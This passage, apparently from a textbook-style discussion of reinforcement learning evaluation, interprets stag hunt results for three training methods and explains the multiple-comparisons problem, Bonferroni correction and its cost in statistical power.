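| Payoff in each group | hare 3 | neither 3.54 | stag 4, hare 3 |
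| Mean payoff over all runs | 3 | 3.54 | 3.5 |
| Mean payoff with a partner from another run | 3 | 3.54 | 2.39 |

> C reached the stag equilibrium more often than A (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.03). B reached neither equilibrium, but each of its hunters could gain only 0.06 by deviating. Further gradient learning would lead them to the stag equilibrium. Ten runs are too few to rank B and C by mean payoff. Policies from different runs of C often fail to coordinate. The results apply to this game and these settings.

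In a game with noisy payoffs, the scores and payoffs within each group would also need intervals. C's intervals would be wide because it has only five runs in each group.

### The costs of reporting more

A table with several measures gives researchers more chances to find one that favors their method. Each of the three methods ranks first or ties for first on at least one measure: A has a NashConv of zero, B has the highest mean payoff, and C has the best single run. Naming the main comparison before training prevents researchers from choosing it to suit the results.

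Each added measure also adds tests, so comparing three methods in pairs on four measures takes 12 tests. If the methods were equally good and the tests independent, there would be a 46% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends either this correction or controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported differences that are not real. *Probe with Participation Trophies* reports a correction over all 290 of its tests.

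Such corrections make real differences harder to detect. With three pairs of methods and one measure, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.017, so the difference between A and C (p = 0.03) is no longer significant. With 20 runs per method and the same shares, p would be 0.0004, which is significant even after correcting for 12 tests.
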